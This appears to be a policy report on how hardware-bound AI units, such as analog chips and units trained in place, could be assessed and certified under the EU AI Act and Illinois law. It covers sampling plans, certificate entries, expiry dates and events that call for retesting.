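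Under the amended AI Act, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the developer assesses its own system for most of the listed uses, and no notified body takes part. An independent evaluator would therefore have no formal role in approving, for example, an analog chip that ranks job applicants. Biometric systems, such as face recognition, need a notified body unless the developer has fully applied the official standards or specifications. The body assesses the developer's quality management and technical documentation and issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". AI in regulated products follows the procedure for that product, which may include testing individual units.

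#### Repair, drift and learning

A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that either affects compliance and was not foreseen or planned by the developer in the first assessment, or alters the system's intended purpose. Recital 128 of the EU AI Act gives a change of operating system as an example. Replacing a broken converter in an analog unit and retraining it around the new part could well qualify, unless the developer had planned for it.

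Drift that the developer foresaw would probably not count as a substantial modification, even if it were large. But the system must continue to meet the requirements. If it stops meeting them and the developer fails to correct this in time, the notified body must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate.

Changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the developer determined them in advance and documented them. The developer of a neural culture cannot predict exactly what each culture will learn, but it could set limits, such as keeping accuracy within five points of the certified value. It is unclear whether a limit on the outcome makes the change "pre-determined". The recital describes learning as adapting how a system carries out its functions, which is a better description of a culture improving at its task than of one acquiring a new ability.

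#### Access for the Commission

The Commission may evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, a power that has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. The European Commission's *Article 92* explains that it can request access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. It is uncertain whether "technical means" would include a visit with measuring equipment. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* describes draft rules that would let the Commission inspect weights and hosting infrastructure, which are the same object in a model trained in place.

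The July amendment gives the Commission's AI Office stronger powers over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office may inspect them remotely or on site, order access to them and enter the company's premises in the EU. The right of entry is no use if the only specimen is in Melbourne. The Office also has the general powers of market inspectors, who can buy products under a cover identity and take them apart. For small mass-produced units, buying this way would prevent the company from hand-picking the specimens.

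#### Models "similarly safe" to one already assessed

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that developers can use to show compliance with the AI Act. For models that pose systemic risks, it requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. Developers may do without external evaluators if they search for qualified ones and find none, or if the model is at least as safe as a reference model that has already gone through the full process. The second exception broadly requires the developer to foresee no materially different risks and to know of no difference between the two models that is likely to increase risk. The new model must also score no more than negligibly higher than the reference model on short tests of the relevant capabilities.

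A developer of hardware-bound units could have one unit evaluated in full and claim the exception for the rest. Chance variation makes it difficult to use test scores to support that claim. If all units come from the same normal distribution, a new unit will outscore the evaluated unit half the time. If new units are allowed to score up to one standard deviation higher, 24% will still exceed the limit. Comparing new units with the average of ten fully evaluated units reduces this to 17%. A wider margin would let more ordinary units through, but also more units that are actually more capable.

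### The Illinois audit

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of leading AI developers when Senate Bill 315 was signed in July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. From 1 January 2028, developers of these models must hire an auditor every year if their annual revenue is above $500 million.

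The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law and with its own safety framework. The audit does not have to include testing any model. If the framework does not commit the company to testing individual units, the company could pass without testing them. The company may also require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying, which could stop the auditor from keeping measurements of a device.

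The definition of a covered model is a larger problem. It is based on the number of "integer or floating-point operations" used in training, and an analog circuit that adjusts its own voltages performs neither. A model trained in software and then written to analog chips is clearly covered if the training was large enough. A model trained in place might fall outside the law however capable it is, unless regulators can convert analog training into an equivalent number of operations. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. This threshold leaves the same gap, but the Commission can also designate models on other grounds.

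### Is each unit a separate model?

Illinois requires developers to publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. If each hardware-bound unit counts as a separate model, a developer could have to publish 20 reports for a fleet of 20.

Product law favours treating the fleet as one model, because all manufactured goods vary a little and regulators would not have time to approve each item separately. The preamble to the July amendment, in the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), distinguishes a "type and model" of AI system from its individual units. If one unit is on the market before the high-risk rules apply, the developer can keep selling other units of that type and model without further certification, provided the design stays the same. The AI Act also defines a general-purpose model by the range of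 tasks it can perform, without mentioning particular weights.

If units are trained in place, a developer who sold one in November 2027 could therefore train and sell others years later under the old rules, even though no independent evaluator had tested any of them.

The case for treating each unit as a separate model begins with a comparison to software. If a developer trains a digital network twice on the same data but from different random starting weights, an evaluator who has tested one of the resulting networks would not assume that the other has the same rare failures. The same reasoning applies to two units trained in place, which also differ in their hardware. The Illinois law describes a model weight as a numerical parameter adjusted through training, and the two units share no such parameter.

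Counting units separately could still weaken regulation. Suppose regulators agree on a way to count analog operations, and each of 20 units takes the equivalent of 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. No unit reaches the Illinois threshold, although together they used 1.2 × 10²⁷. A developer could then try to avoid the audit by arguing that its units are separate models.

The origin of a device's weights is the most useful guide to whether it needs its own evaluation. Chips programmed from one reference file and never individually retrained are best treated as one model, as long as their measured differences stay within the limits on the type certificate. Units trained in place or individually retrained need separate tests of behaviour, even if they share documents about the circuit and the training method. To decide whether a law applies, regulators should add up the training of every unit of the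 design.

### Choosing a scheme for 20 units and for 100,000

Suppose one developer has built 20 large units and trained each in place, while another makes 100,000 small chips programmed from one reference file. In both cases a unit is bad if it fails in at least one trial in 1,000, and a trial takes two minutes. These schemes would be reasonable:

| | 20 large units | 100,000 small chips |
|---|---|---|
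| Modules | G for each unit | B for the design, D for the factory, F for each batch |
| Units that the evaluator tests | 20 | 2,900 (29 from each of 100 batches) |
| Trials per unit | 10,130 | 9,150 |
| Failures allowed per unit | 2 | 4 |
| Trials in total | 202,600 | 26.5 million |
| Time, with units running side by side | 14 days | 13 days per batch |

To be 95% confident that all 20 large units are good, the evaluator needs about 6,000 trials on each without a failure, but this test would also reject many good units. A unit that fails on average once in 10,000 trials has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 6,000, so the evaluator would reject about nine out of 20 such units. Allowing up to two failures in 10,130 trials protects equally well against bad units and reduces the chance of rejecting a unit this good to 8%.

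If the evaluator has to test the 20 units one after another, the work takes 281 days, and the first results are about nine months old by the end. If each trial takes an hour, testing a single unit takes 422 days. The evaluator would then probably have to settle for a weaker claim, such as that the unit fails in fewer than one trial in 100, which takes about 1,000 trials, or 42 days, to show.

For the small chips, the type examination starts with the reference file, which the evaluator can test on as many computers as necessary. The evaluator then measures how much chips from the first production run differ from one another. With ten chips, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. Under Module D, the notified body checks that the factory reads back every chip's weights and gives each chip a short standard test.

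If all 29 chips drawn from a batch of 1,000 pass, the evaluator can be 95% confident that no more than about 10% of the batch is bad. Even when every chip fails only once in 10,000 trials, about seven of the 100 batches will have a sampled chip that exceeds the limit of four failures by chance. The plan has to state in advance what happens to those batches, for example that the evaluator tests every chip in them. If seven of the 2,900 sampled chips exceed the limit, the share of bad chips in the whole production could be as high as 0.5%.

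Up to 500 of the 100,000 chips could therefore be bad. For a chip that recognises spoken commands, customers might accept this and rely on a warranty. If a single bad chip could help its owner build a weapon, sampling is not enough, because people would look for the bad ones. Testing all 100,000 chips to the same standard would take 915 million trials. The chips could be tested in parallel, so the main obstacle would be the number of test benches.

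If the small units were trained in place, the evaluator could still use random sampling to support a claim about the share of bad units. But the evaluator would have no reference file to test, and a customer who wanted to know about a particular unit would need unit verification.

### What the certificate should state

A certificate for one of the large units could contain these entries:

| Entry | Example |
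|---|---|
| Unit | Serial number, seal number and a record of its answers to a set of marker items |
| Design | Circuit version and training record |
| Claim | Fails in fewer than one trial in 1,000 on the named test, with 95% confidence for the whole fleet |
| Evidence | 10,130 trials on the unit itself, 3 to 17 November 2026, with one failure |
| Conditions | English prompts of up to 500 words, at 20°C to 25°C, within two weeks of calibration |
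| Not tested | Other languages, images and deliberate attacks |
| Expiry | 17 May 2027, or earlier after an event that requires retesting |

A certificate for a small chip would have to give the batch number and state whether the evaluator tested that chip or only others from its batch.

#### Setting the expiry date

The expiry date should depend on how close the unit is to the limit and how fast it drifts. If the score falls steadily, the certificate can last for

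(measured score − uncertainty − required score) / largest expected fall per month

Suppose a unit has to refuse at least 70% of harmful requests. It refuses 80%, with an uncertainty of three percentage points, and its refusal rate falls by at most one point a month. The certificate can then last (80 − 3 − 70) / 1 = 7 months.

Drift is often uneven over time. In the simulations of Phi-3-mini on phase-change memory, more than half of the first year's drop in medical exam score came in the first month. The first retest of such a chip should therefore come early, and later ones can be further apart. The AI Act allows certificates to last up to four years for listed uses and five for regulated products. Either period would be far too long for such a chip without checks in between, and much longer than a neural culture in a CL1 would live.

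Brundage and colleagues recommend combining periodic in-depth audits with reviews after major changes and continuous automatic monitoring. For a hardware-bound unit, the monitoring could be a weekly run of marker items. The alarm threshold has to account for the number of checks. If each weekly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an unchanged unit has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Setting the threshold so that the chance is 0.1% per check reduces the yearly figure to 5%.

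#### Events that require retesting

| Event | What the evaluator should repeat |
|---|---|
| The unit moves to another site | The marker items before and after, and the full test if the answers have changed |
| A power failure, or a period outside the temperature range | The marker items |
| Engineers recalibrate the unit or rewrite its weights | The marker items and the failure-rate test |
| Engineers replace a part | The same, and any test that depends on the part |
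| Somebody retrains the unit | Everything, as for a new unit |
| The marker items show drift beyond the limit | The full test, with the certificate suspended until the unit passes |
| Another unit of the design fails in a new way | The item that caused the failure, and variants of it |
| Researchers publish a new type of attack | Tests with that attack |

In the last two cases nothing has happened to the unit itself, so its owner may not realise the certificate is in doubt. Module B gives the notified body a similar duty to follow the state of the art. If new knowledge suggests that an approved type may no longer comply, the body must decide whether to investigate further and, if so, inform the manufacturer.

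Other rules in the modules make it harder to shop around for a favourable result. A manufacturer applying for a type examination must declare in writing that it has not applied to another notified body, and the bodies must tell each other about certificates they refuse or withdraw. Hardware-bound units need the same protection. A bad unit with a 5% chance of passing each test has a 23% chance of getting at least one certificate if its developer can take it to five evaluators without telling them about each other.
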